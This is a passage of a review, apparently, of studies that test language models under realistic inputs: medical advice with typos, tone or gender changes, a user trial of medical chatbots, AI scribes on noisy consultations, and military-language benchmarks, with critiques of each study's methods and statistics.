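After most alterations, the models stopped recommending a visit to a clinician more often for women than for men, and this change was more often wrong for women. Advice about self-management changed more often for men, but a larger share of women received wrong advice to stay at home. Gourabathina and colleagues report about 7% more errors for women than for men when messages contained extra spaces. The example of this alteration is also the one that contains the stray "male".

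The women and men in these messages had different illnesses, which may explain part of the gap. If the women's cases were closer to the borderline between staying at home and seeing a doctor, small changes in wording would more often change the advice they received. Comparing each message with its gender-swapped copy avoids this problem because the illness stays the same. The published averages combine women rewritten as men with men rewritten as women, so they can't show which group receives less care. A tester should report the two directions separately.

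The researchers also removed the gender from each message and asked the models to guess it. The best model was right only 55% of the time, yet the advice still differed between the patients it took for women and those it took for men. The researchers conclude that a model's impression of a patient's gender affects its advice, but the illness could instead influence both the guess and the advice. For example, GPT-4 never recommended urgent action for a cancer patient it had guessed to be a woman, perhaps because it guessed "woman" more often for less urgent problems. A tester could separate these explanations by stating the gender in each message and changing only that.

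### Diagnosis in conversation

In a further experiment, the researchers asked the model to diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exam questions. The model received either a written description of the case, one answer from a patient simulated by GPT-4, a longer conversation with that patient, or a summary of the conversation. The researchers left out uncertain and dramatic wording because clinicians, not patients, had written the cases.

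The other seven alterations lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 percentage points for written descriptions, 6.9 for a single answer, 7.6 for longer conversations and 7.2 for summaries. In these figures, the loss is almost the same without any conversation, although Gourabathina and colleagues write that conversation amplifies the problem.

Scores fell by 6.5 to 7.5 points with typos and by 6.3 to 7.7 with lower case, which is strangely similar for such different alterations. A simulated patient that answers in its own words would probably not repeat most typos from the case description. Perhaps something else differed between the original and altered runs. Repeating the original cases, as the researchers did with the patients' messages, would help to rule this out.

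### Do typing errors still matter?

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive and Calibrate*, found that typos reduced a newer model's accuracy much less. Their test, RobustMed-Bench, consists of questions about medical images. They inserted, deleted, swapped and replaced letters in the questions, and measured accuracy on the questions that had a fixed set of answers.

| Model | Original questions | Questions with typos |
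|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini (2025) | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 70.7% | 66.8% |
| Lingshu-7B, a medical model (2025) | 78.6% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 73.9% | 66.8% |
| InternVL-3-9B (2025) | 75.7% | 59.3% |

These percentages are all consistent with a set of 280 questions. If so, GPT-5-Mini gave only seven fewer correct answers overall. On free-text questions, its score for word overlap with the reference answer fell from 49.2 to 45.7, though some of that fall may come from harmless differences in wording.

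Everyday wording hurt performance even less in *CLINIC*, a test of medical questions in 15 languages. Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) rewrote factual multiple-choice questions the way a patient might ask them and ran both versions on 13 models. Accuracy changed by a percentage point or less in almost every comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), for instance, scored 80% on both versions in widely used languages such as English and Spanish. In languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Nepali, it scored 45% on the original questions and 44% on the rewritten ones. The language of the question therefore affected accuracy far more than whether the wording was formal or colloquial.

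*CLINIC* also includes questions with misspelled medical terms, but it scores each answer by its similarity to the model's answer to the original question. This is a weak test of advice, since an answer that recommends a drug and one that advises against it can be worded almost identically.

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that missing words hurt models' performance more than typos did. They misspelled words, replaced them with words that sound similar, or deleted them. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of tweets, sort medical abstracts by disease and answer questions about medical notes. One of the models was BlueBERT, a small medical model from 2019. The results list the other two only as GPT and Llama, so it is hard to say how current the findings are.

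A summary of 72 results included 24 for each kind of alteration. Performance fell by at least 5% in 9 of the tests with typos, 7 of those with similar-sounding words and 16 of those with deleted words. It fell by more than half in four of the tests with deleted words and in none of the others. The most severe versions misspelled or deleted half of the words, far more than one would expect in most real messages.

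Across all their results, Joshi and colleagues found that performance sometimes improved after an alteration, but one of their examples suggests caution about such gains. The reference answer for an abstract about gallbladder cancer was "digestive disease", but the model chose "neoplasm", meaning a tumour. After the researchers damaged the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model gave the expected answer. Its original answer was also reasonable, so it scored better only because it had lost relevant information.

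A rambling message can add misleading facts as well as omit useful ones. In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 3,600 sets of three patient narratives, one each with no, moderate and heavy noise. They trained three older models on clear narratives and tested them on all three kinds.

| Model | Clear | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
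| BERT (2018) | 98.3% | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| ClinicalBERT (2019) | 97.9% | 83.8% | 86.2% |
| Flan-T5 (2022) | 97.1% | 92.5% | 87.1% |

In one example, the clear version mentions sensitive skin and dents in the nails, and the correct diagnosis is psoriasis. The heavily noisy version adds hives, pollen and a new cat, which all suggest an allergy, so a model that changes its diagnosis may be responding sensibly to new information. The models tested are also much smaller than current chatbots and were trained only on clear narratives, so their drop in performance is probably a poor guide to how a chatbot would do.

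### Two readings of the evidence

Typing errors probably no longer affect stronger models much. GPT-5-Mini lost far less accuracy than the small open models did, and Tsuji and colleagues saw the same advantage for larger models when they put typos into dictionary definitions. Gourabathina and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on random insertions and replacements, which tend to be harder for models than real typing mistakes. Even these typos did not clearly increase advice to self-manage.

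None of these medical studies includes a model released in 2026. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Ryu and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 (March 2026) changed its answer on only about 2% of passages with typos or informal spelling. Those passages were not medical, but a model that handles them this well can probably also read a misspelled message about a rash.

The case for continued concern is that wording may affect a model's advice more than its answers to factual questions. In RobustMed-Bench and the colloquial part of *CLINIC*, each question has a definite answer, and a few typos or everyday words rarely make another option look right. Whether a patient should wait or see a doctor is often a close call, so a slight change in how the model reads the message can change its advice. Dramatic wording had the largest effect in the main experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues, and better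 spelling correction would not remove that effect. Neither RobustMed-Bench nor *CLINIC* tests anything like it on a decision about care.

Missing facts are a different problem again, since even a very capable model can at best notice the gap and ask.

These findings are therefore compatible. Typos probably matter much less for current models than for those from 2023, at least when the question has a factual answer. How tone affects the advice of current models is still unknown. Testing this would take only 6,240 answers per model, if each of the 208 messages is run three times in its original version and in each of nine altered versions. A tester should include the second run of the original messages and add copies with one important fact removed. Experts would have to write new reference answers for those copies.

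### What people tell a model

A test that starts with a finished message leaves out the person who has to write it and act on the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) included that person in a randomised trial led from Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked them to act as if the problems were their own.

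Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (all 2024), or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant assessed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

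The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with the models' responses in conversations with participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right course of action, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

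The participants' own final answers were much worse. In each of the three groups that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which would mean about 47% of its answers if the rate among model users was one third. The groups chose the right course of action about equally often, in roughly 43% of cases, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

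Part of the loss came from participants leaving out information. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 of the opening messages gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete opening messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

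In one scenario, a student suddenly gets an extremely severe headache at the cinema. The sudden onset is an important sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Someone who writes only "my head really hurts" leaves out the main clue that distinguishes a haemorrhage from an ordinary headache.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of such a bleed in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Gourabathina and colleagues produced this kind of inconsistency artificially, but a single pair of messages can't show whether the wording or the model's random variation caused it here. In other conversations, a model built its answer around an incidental detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia.

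Even when a model named a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answer, which a test of the model's replies alone would not have detected. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

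The participants were not ill, which limits how far the results apply to patients. Someone with a real headache knows when it began and can answer questions that a written scenario does not cover. But the participants had a clear description, and a real patient may not know which symptoms matter. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions than these three did, and repeating the trial with them would show whether that helps users make better decisions.

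### Whether simulated patients can stand in for real ones

Trials with hundreds of people are expensive, so developers often use exam questions or have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues checked both methods against their trial. They collected medical exam questions on the same topics as the scenarios and compared the models' exam scores with the scores of people using the models, for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The exam scores were higher in 26 of the 30, and they were largely unrelated to how well people did with the model's help.

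They then replaced each participant with a simulated one. The simulated users got better results than the real ones and varied less, and their results correlated only weakly with those of the trial. One likely reason is that a language model with the whole scenario in its instructions describes the symptoms more completely and clearly than most people do. The conversations in the study by Gourabathina and colleagues also used a simulated patient, so they too may be a poor guide to how real patients would fare.

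Before relying on simulated patients, a tester should compare their messages with those in a few dozen real conversations. If half of the real patients leave out an important symptom in their first message and the simulated ones almost never do, the simulation will overstate how well the model works. The tester could then set the simulated patients to omit facts at the observed rate, and check against new real conversations whether the simulation better predicts the model's performance.

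## Testing on recorded consultations

An AI scribe usually records the consultation on a phone, with the patient's permission. After transcription, a language model leaves out the small talk and arranges the rest under headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician then corrects the draft and signs it. Experts cited in *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* (KFF Health News) estimate that a third of providers in the United States have access to such software. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA, 2026) says it had given the software to all its primary care providers by June 2026.

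A tester can score the transcript, the draft or the signed note. Most of the studies below score the draft, so they show how many errors the clinician would have to catch. The reference answers should contain only what someone said aloud. As the nursing researcher Maxim Topaz points out in Federal Practitioner, a scribe can't document what the doctor notices during an examination but never mentions.

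### The same consultation with added noise

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a paired test on 272 staged consultations in English, totalling about 52 hours. They mixed each recording with background noise from an office, a cafeteria or traffic, and separately with recordings of other people talking, at three levels. The consultation had about 32 times the power of the added sound at the mildest level (15 decibels), 10 times at the middle level (10 decibels) and about 3 times at the harshest (5 decibels).

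OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 (2023) transcribed every version, and Qwen3-235B (2025) turned each transcript into a structured note, with the same instructions and settings each time. GPT-5.2 (2025) listed the facts in a human transcript of the consultation, and physicians corrected the list to produce the reference answers. GPT-5.2 then scored each note from 1 to 5. Jiang and colleagues called a note unsafe if it scored 1 or 2, which requires at least one major error, such as a missing warning sign or a wrong time.

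| | No added sound | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise: word error rate | 16.54% | 17.25% | 18.02% | 20.63% |
| Background noise: unsafe notes | 13.6% | 27.2% | 25.7% | 40.4% |
| Other voices: unsafe notes | 13.6% | 66.9% | 78.7% | 91.5% |

The mildest background noise added only 0.71 percentage points to the word error rate, or about 7 more errors per 1,000 words, but it doubled the number of unsafe notes from 37 to 74. This increase is very unlikely to be chance, because McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.001 even if the two sets of unsafe notes did not overlap. The number of unsafe notes fell by four between 15 and 10 decibels, which is probably chance.

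The net difference of 0.71 points may understate how much the transcripts changed, because noise can correct some of Whisper's errors while introducing others.

Other voices did far more damage. Even at the mildest level, 75% of the notes gained at least one false safety-critical entry that was absent from the clean version. Yet Qwen3 gave the patient the same urgency as before in 92% of cases, so a tester who compared only urgency would have missed most of the harm.

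The scoring isn't fully consistent, however. The false entries appeared in 205 notes, but GPT-5.2 rated only 182 notes unsafe, although it was instructed to treat a safety-critical invention as the worst kind of failure. At least 23 notes therefore either got too high a score or contained an entry that the researchers' program wrongly counted as false. GPT-5.2 also helped write the reference answers, and Jiang and colleagues don't report comparing its scores with physicians' ratings.

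Several other things limit how far the results apply to scribes on the market. The study used one transcription system, from 2023, whereas a commercial scribe might use a newer one or filter out noise first. The researchers also added the noise after the recording. In a noisy room, people speak up and ask each other to repeat things, which should help. But real visits can also include extra speakers, such as a relative, and side conversations, such as one about parking. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six scribes in Canada, found that both affected the quality of the notes.

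### Lost negations, changed units and invented symptoms

The paper's examples show how a few wrong words can do serious harm. One patient describes a red, tender patch of skin and says, "I don't see that larger circular rash." Such a rash can be a sign of Lyme disease. The noisy transcript leaves out "don't", so the note records a symptom the patient denied. Another patient can climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless, but the transcript has "three or four steps", which suggests a severe illness. A third has had intense pain for two hours, but the transcript gives two days, the same error as in the invented chest pain example in the first section.

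In the fourth example, a patient complains of an ache in the right ankle. The noisy transcript then includes two sentences that were not in the consultation: "Have you noticed blood in your stool at all? I take Metformin." Whisper generates text one token at a time, much like a language model, so it can fill an unclear stretch of sound with sentences typical of a medical interview.

A careful language model might flag the sudden question about blood in the stool, but nothing would mark the three or four steps as an error. A tester can measure such errors by marking every negation, number, unit, time and drug name in the reference transcript and reporting the error rate for those words alone. Even without added sound, 19% of Jiang and colleagues' transcripts had at least one medically relevant negation wrong.

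### Making the model quote its evidence

Jiang and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no fine-tuning. Qwen3 drafts the note and attaches an exact quotation from the transcript to each entry that matters for safety. The same model then checks the draft against the transcript and removes anything unsupported. Finally, a simple program deletes every quotation that doesn't match the transcript character for character and empties any high-stakes field that has no quotation left, which forces an abstention.

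At the loudest level, this check reduced unsafe notes from 40.4% to 33.5% with background noise and from 91.5% to 71.0% with other voices. Most of the problem remained, as expected, because the check compares the note with the transcript and not with the recording. The transcript of the ankle consultation contains "I take Metformin", so that statement would pass, as would the circular rash.

The remedy can remove only what the language model itself added or what looks out of place. It may also empty a correct field if the model changed a comma in the quotation. Jiang and colleagues tested it only at 5 decibels, so their results don't show how much correct information it would remove from notes on quiet consultations, or whether it would lower the share of those notes that are unsafe, which is 13.6%.

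### Eleven scribes against human note-takers

Background noise also did the most damage in a comparison of 11 AI scribes with clinicians, which Ashok Reddy and colleagues published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 17 April 2026. Secondary reports disagree about where the study came from. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) attributes it to the Veterans Health Administration, the VA's health service, and Reddy works for the VA in Seattle and at the University of Washington. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* cites the paper in the *Annals*. TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* instead names *JAMA Network Open* and the University of Virginia, perhaps because someone took "VA" to mean Virginia.

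Actors played the patients in five primary care visits. According to NEJM Clinician, the 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from the same recording of each visit, and six raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The raters judged ten qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness, on a five-point scale, so totals could range from 10 to 50. The scores for the two visits with accents come from Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), which reposts a news report.

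| Visit | Difficulty | Clinicians | AI scribes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Both speakers in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure | None | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient with diabetes | Both speakers with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The first three gaps were statistically significant and the last two were not. Across all visits, the scribes' notes scored furthest below the human notes on thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of 5, followed by organisation and usefulness, by just over a point each, according to HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026).

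Nobody recorded the back-pain visit without the noise, so some of the 23.5-point gap may be due to the case itself. But the scribes were only 5.6 points behind on the visit with clear audio, and back pain alone seems unlikely to quadruple that gap. Jiang and colleagues' results also make noise the more likely cause.

The figure of 20.3 is an average, and individual scribes' scores could differ widely. If five scribes had produced almost empty notes and scored 10, and the other six had scored 29, the average would be about the same. Contracts with the vendors prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for individual scribes, so a hospital can't tell from this study whether the one it is considering would work well in a noisy room.

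The clinicians also had an advantage because they were not writing between appointments. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from a working outpatient clinic, where the AI notes scored slightly higher than the clinicians' (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40).

### Accents and speech impairments

The visits with accents had the smallest gaps in the table. Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026) studied accents more systematically in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, testing a single scribe in Bristol in 2025. They had synthetic voices read consultation transcripts from five scenarios with American, Chinese, Indian, Irish or Scottish accents, or with a neutral reference voice. Sometimes the patient had the accent and sometimes the doctor. They also recorded people with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents playing the patient.

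The number of errors in the notes did not differ significantly by the patient's accent (p = 0.851) or the doctor's (p = 0.98). Most errors were omissions. In another part of the study, actors played patients with five personality types, and personality type made no significant difference either.

The accent test had 70 consultations, or only about five for each accent in each role. With these numbers, Draper and colleagues could have detected a large effect but might easily have missed one extra omission per note. Synthetic voices also speak fluently, whereas a patient speaking a second language might have to search for a word. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, warns that transcription errors may particularly affect groups underrepresented among speakers. The Bristol results are reassuring about one scribe and clear speech, but a hospital where many patients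 have strong accents should still test those patients as a separate stratum.

When transcribing accented speech, the scribe sometimes misheard the ends of words in a way that affected negation. "Can" and "can't", for example, differ only at the end.

Speech impairments had a clearer effect. Draper and colleagues played the scribe public recordings of people with five kinds of impairment and counted the words it recognised. It did almost perfectly with cleft palate and vowel disorders but much worse (p < 0.001) with phonological impairment, in which a speaker regularly replaces or leaves out certain sounds. The recordings were not consultations, so the scribe wrote no notes from them, and the effect on a patient's record is unknown.

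### A count of errors in 565 notes

Ratings of quality don't show what is wrong with a note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, counted individual errors in the output of three unnamed commercial scribes, mostly from August 2026. (Fox's address is at Composo, a company that sells software for evaluating AI, though not a scribe.) They used 142 consultations:

- 57 from UK primary care, with real clinicians and actors as patients
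- 45 staged outpatient visits from a US collection, also without real patients
- 40 that the researchers wrote, 30 of which contained planted traps

Scribes B and C listened to the audio and wrote one note per consultation. Scribe A received a transcript and wrote two notes in different formats. One consultation has a note only from scribe C, which brings the total to 565 notes.

Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) read every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 (2026) then each compared these with the full transcript and note, under instructions to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 (March 2026) decided. This left 618 candidates. Many are repeats, because several readings could find the same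 error, and by one estimate there are about 265 distinct errors.

At least one of the 618 appeared in 177 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate was 21.3% for scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Scribe A did not have to transcribe anything, so its lower rate does not show that it is the best product.

In many of the errors, a scribe fills a gap that it should have left empty. In one recording, the patient's name is inaudible, and the note gives it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In another, a patient with chest pain gives an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note records an allergy to aspirin, which might lead a doctor to withhold it during a heart attack. Notes on telephone consultations describe physical examinations that could not have taken place. The scribes had no access to patient records, which would have supplied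 at least the name and sex. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

Other errors come from following a conversation too literally. For example, a clinician proposes a thumb splint, immediately corrects himself and chooses a wrist brace, but the note records that the thumb splint was applied. The transcript contains every word needed to get this right, so a better transcription program would not help.

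Two clinicians checked samples of the candidates without knowing which had survived. One, a co-author, accepted 20 of 21 surviving errors. The other, who had no connection with the study, accepted all 12. However, they also accepted all 13 rejected candidates they saw. The models may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with any criticism they were shown. Including some plainly false candidates would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

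### Why error rates differ between studies

The standard that reviewers apply can change an error rate more than the choice of scribe does. Fox and colleagues showed this by having Claude Opus 5 re-review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes. They gave it the same evidence but told it to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

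| Reviewer | Candidates accepted | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 to settle splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

"Lenient" here means readier to accept criticism of the scribe, so it produces the harsher verdict on the scribe. The 28% figure is closer to the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute, and 97% is closer to the share that a careful colleague would want to edit, but neither is the true rate. Changing the reviewing model while keeping the strict instructions doubled the rate.

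How strictly reviewers judge errors affects the counts of some kinds more than others. Omissions make up between 54% and 86% of the errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare, but only 23.1% in theirs. A reviewer can check the transcript to see whether a drug was mentioned, but has to judge whether a missing detail belonged in the note. Their strict reviewers accepted 24.6% of the candidates for invented content and 6.1% of those for omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, 10 were rejected because the detail appeared elsewhere in the note. A reviewer who expects details to appear under the matching heading, such as an allergy under "allergies", would have counted those as omissions.

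Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Asgari and others that found invented content in 1.47% of sentences in model-written notes. If a note has 20 sentences and the errors are independent, the share of notes with at least one invention would be 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%, which is much closer to an error in a third of notes. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that physicians found in an earlier pilot by Taylor and others, even though the two studies reviewed notes in very different ways.

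The difficulty of the inputs also varies between studies. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* attributes its relatively low quality scores partly to deliberately challenging scenarios. Jiang and colleagues' 13.6% for clean recordings can't be compared with the 31.3% for the three scribes either, because the recordings, the required content and the definition of a bad note all differed.

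Finally, a scribe's error rate needs to be compared with that of clinicians. Fox and colleagues had no clinicians' notes on the same consultations, but they cite a scribe vendor's own evaluation, by Palm and others, that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. The 20% could mean that physicians also write things nobody said, or that the reviewers were quick to call something invented. Either way, reporting only the 31% would have made the scribe look worse relative to physicians than it was.

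To compare two scribes, a hospital should therefore play both the same recordings through the microphones it plans to use, with and without the noise of its own clinics. It should include notes written by its own clinicians and have the same reviewers judge all the notes under one written standard, without knowing who or what wrote each one. It will also need a fairly large sample, because the 115 notes that Fox and colleagues reviewed again gave a confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to distinguish two products whose true rates are ten points apart.

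## Testing on military language

Armed forces, like hospitals, use the same abbreviation for different things. In an air force, "FAC" usually means a forward air controller, who directs aircraft onto targets from near the front line. In a navy, it usually means a fast attack craft, a small armed boat. A headquarters that receives reports from both services has to work out from the rest of the message which one "FAC 2 KM N" refers to. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a NATO research team stressed the need for accurate knowledge of military language and jargon, especially in chatbots.

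Doctrine, the official guidance on how forces operate, also gives everyday words specific meanings. When a US Army unit "fixes" an enemy force, it stops that force from leaving a place for a set time. In targeting, to "fix" a target is to determine its position. In a pump log, "fix" would mean a repair.

Standard military message formats leave out most of the words that could clarify an ambiguous term. US troops learn to report an enemy's size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment in that order, using the acronym "SALUTE". In the US Army's nine-line request for medical evacuation, the letter B means that a patient needs urgent surgery on line 3, but on line 4 it means that a hoist is needed. If a program drops the line numbers, nobody can tell which meaning applies.

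The vocabulary also changes. The US Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War, so a model has to recognise both names. A route name, such as "Blue" in the first section's invented message, applies only to one operation. Other names are classified, so their meanings should not appear in any public text a model learned from.

### Questions taken from manuals

The public tests mostly cover doctrine. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes an early one, MilBench. Ruiz and Sell, of the US Army's Research and Analysis Center, built it to evaluate TRACLM, a series of small models they had fine-tuned on more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications.

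Four parts of MilBench have 10,000 items each, adapted from an older set of military language tests. In these, the model has to fill in a missing word, or judge whether one sentence follows another, means the same as another or paraphrases a paragraph. The fifth part has 577 multiple-choice questions from courses for cadets and officers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Army courses | Missing word | Next sentence | Paraphrase | Same meaning |
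|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v3 (2024) | 69.9 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 65.7 | 73.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (2023) | 60.8 | 66.2 | 75.1 | 62.4 | 73.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct (2023) | 70.3 | 76.6 | 57.9 | 43.8 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) | 72.9 | 75.1 | 59.5 | 67.5 | 63.4 |

TRACLM-v3 and Mistral-7B-Instruct share the same base model, so the nine-point gap on the Army courses suggests that training on Army publications helped. But Llama-3-8B, a general model, did at least as well as TRACLM-v3 on those questions. Its lead of about 17 questions could be due to chance.

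In the last column, five of the seven models that Ruiz and Sell compared scored between 73.3% and 73.9%, which looks suspicious. Probably about 74% of the pairs have the same correct answer, and these models gave it almost every time. The first version of TRACLM, which scored 23.2%, may have almost always given the other answer. If so, this part of the test measures very little of a model's grasp of military language. Testers can detect this problem by reporting the score a program would get if it always gave the most common answer.

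The items are also cleaner than the collection they came from. Ruiz and Sell removed every record with a run of ten or more underscores, which usually marks a blank to fill in, and every record with a character outside the basic English set. These removals are reasonable for a test of doctrine, but a test on operational inputs needs forms with blanks and text with stray characters. A high score on MilBench shows that a model has learned what Army courses teach and how Army publications are written.

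Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, describe a newer test, which shares its name with the report format but contains no such reports. Its questions come from US doctrine and from official defence news, which covers exercises, deployments and new equipment. Qwen3-30B (2025) wrote them from 1,200 passages, and GPT-5 (2025) then removed those it judged unclear or unsupported, along with multiple-choice questions it judged too easy. This left 2,638 open questions and 973 multiple-choice ones. Five practitioners from a defence company checked 400 of these and accepted all of them, though a question could fail one criterion and still be accepted.

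| Model | Open questions (0–100) | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base (2025) | 56.0 | 72.0% |
| Salute-LLM (2026) | 64.5 | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B (2025) | 62.8 | 78.1% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 72.3 | 92.2% |

Park and colleagues made Salute-LLM by training Qwen3-8B-Base further on doctrine, defence news and general examples, keeping the 1,200 test passages out of the training data. Salute-LLM's gain of 14 points on multiple choice is large, but some of it may come from learning the style of the questions, because Qwen3-30B also wrote the defence questions and answers in the training data. GPT-5's score may also be a little high, because it helped choose the questions and any whose official answer it judged wrong would probably have been removed.

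Park and colleagues print sample questions from their training data, which was produced by the same process as the test. The samples are complete, correctly spelled sentences. One asks why "dynamic target" is an incorrect term. The answer is that "dynamic" describes a way of targeting, while the target itself is scheduled, on-call, unscheduled or unanticipated. Answering correctly shows knowledge of doctrine. But the manuals probably correct the phrase because people use it, and a model given a log containing "DYN TGT" has to work out what the writer meant. A high score on this test shows knowledge of official terms and public defence news, mostly American and all in English.

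### A small model's claim to match GPT-5

A model that runs on a laptop would be useful to troops who have no network connection or who handle secret data. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe their company's model, which can run on a laptop. They fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, and compared the resulting model with GPT-5 on four test sets they built. They claim that their model matches or exceeds GPT-5 on military tasks, with two exceptions.

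The published error rates are only relative. The table shows how many more or fewer errors EdgeRunner 20B made than GPT-5 at the same reasoning setting.

| Test set | Questions | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | 27% fewer (p = 0.10) | 35% fewer (p = 0.02) |
| Combat medic | 446 | 32% more (p = 0.08) | 69% more (p = 0.002) |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more (p = 0.42) | 9% fewer (p = 0.81) |
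| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer (p = 0.003) | 5% fewer (p = 0.005) |

With low reasoning, EdgeRunner 20B did significantly worse on general knowledge, but the other three differences could be due to chance. Overall, it won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven.

FitzGerald and colleagues call any result with a p-value above 0.05 a tie, and count ties as matching GPT-5. But a tie can also mean the test was too small to detect a difference. On the cyber questions, 39% more errors counted as a tie. To show that two models are about equally good, a tester should decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable, such as 10% more errors, and then check that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit.

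The published standard errors also give a rough idea of the hidden scores. If a model gets a share e of n questions wrong, and each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error as a fraction of e is

√((1 − e) / (n × e)).

For GPT-5 with medium reasoning on the 5,000 general questions, this fraction is 0.0173, which gives an e of about 0.40. GPT-5 therefore seems to have got about 40% of these questions wrong, and EdgeRunner 20B about 38%. On the combat medic questions, the same calculation gives GPT-5 an error rate of only about 3% to 6%, so the 69% increase in the table amounts to two or three more wrong answers per hundred.

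The developer had an advantage because it also built the tests. For three of the four sets, it adapted the process that had produced its training data, and three Army officers then checked the questions and answers. FitzGerald and colleagues removed questions that closely matched training examples, but they had still trained their model on similar questions, probably from many of the same publications. GPT-5 had to answer without the manuals, although a soldier using it could often attach the relevant one. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth set, on cyber operations, without AI. That set gives the fairest comparison, but it is also the smallest.

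FitzGerald and colleagues keep the questions hidden "for reasons of national security", but invite US service members and civil servants to request an audit. They describe each item as a realistic question that a user might ask, paired with an answer from doctrine. A high score would show that a model can answer users' questions about doctrine, but not that it can read their patrol reports.

### Outdated terms and refusals

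The US Army War College, which trains senior officers, gave four models its oral examination in February and March 2026. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) call this test MilBench, but it is unrelated to the Army's 2024 test of the same name. Eight faculty members questioned the models aloud, starting with questions from the list students receive and then improvising.

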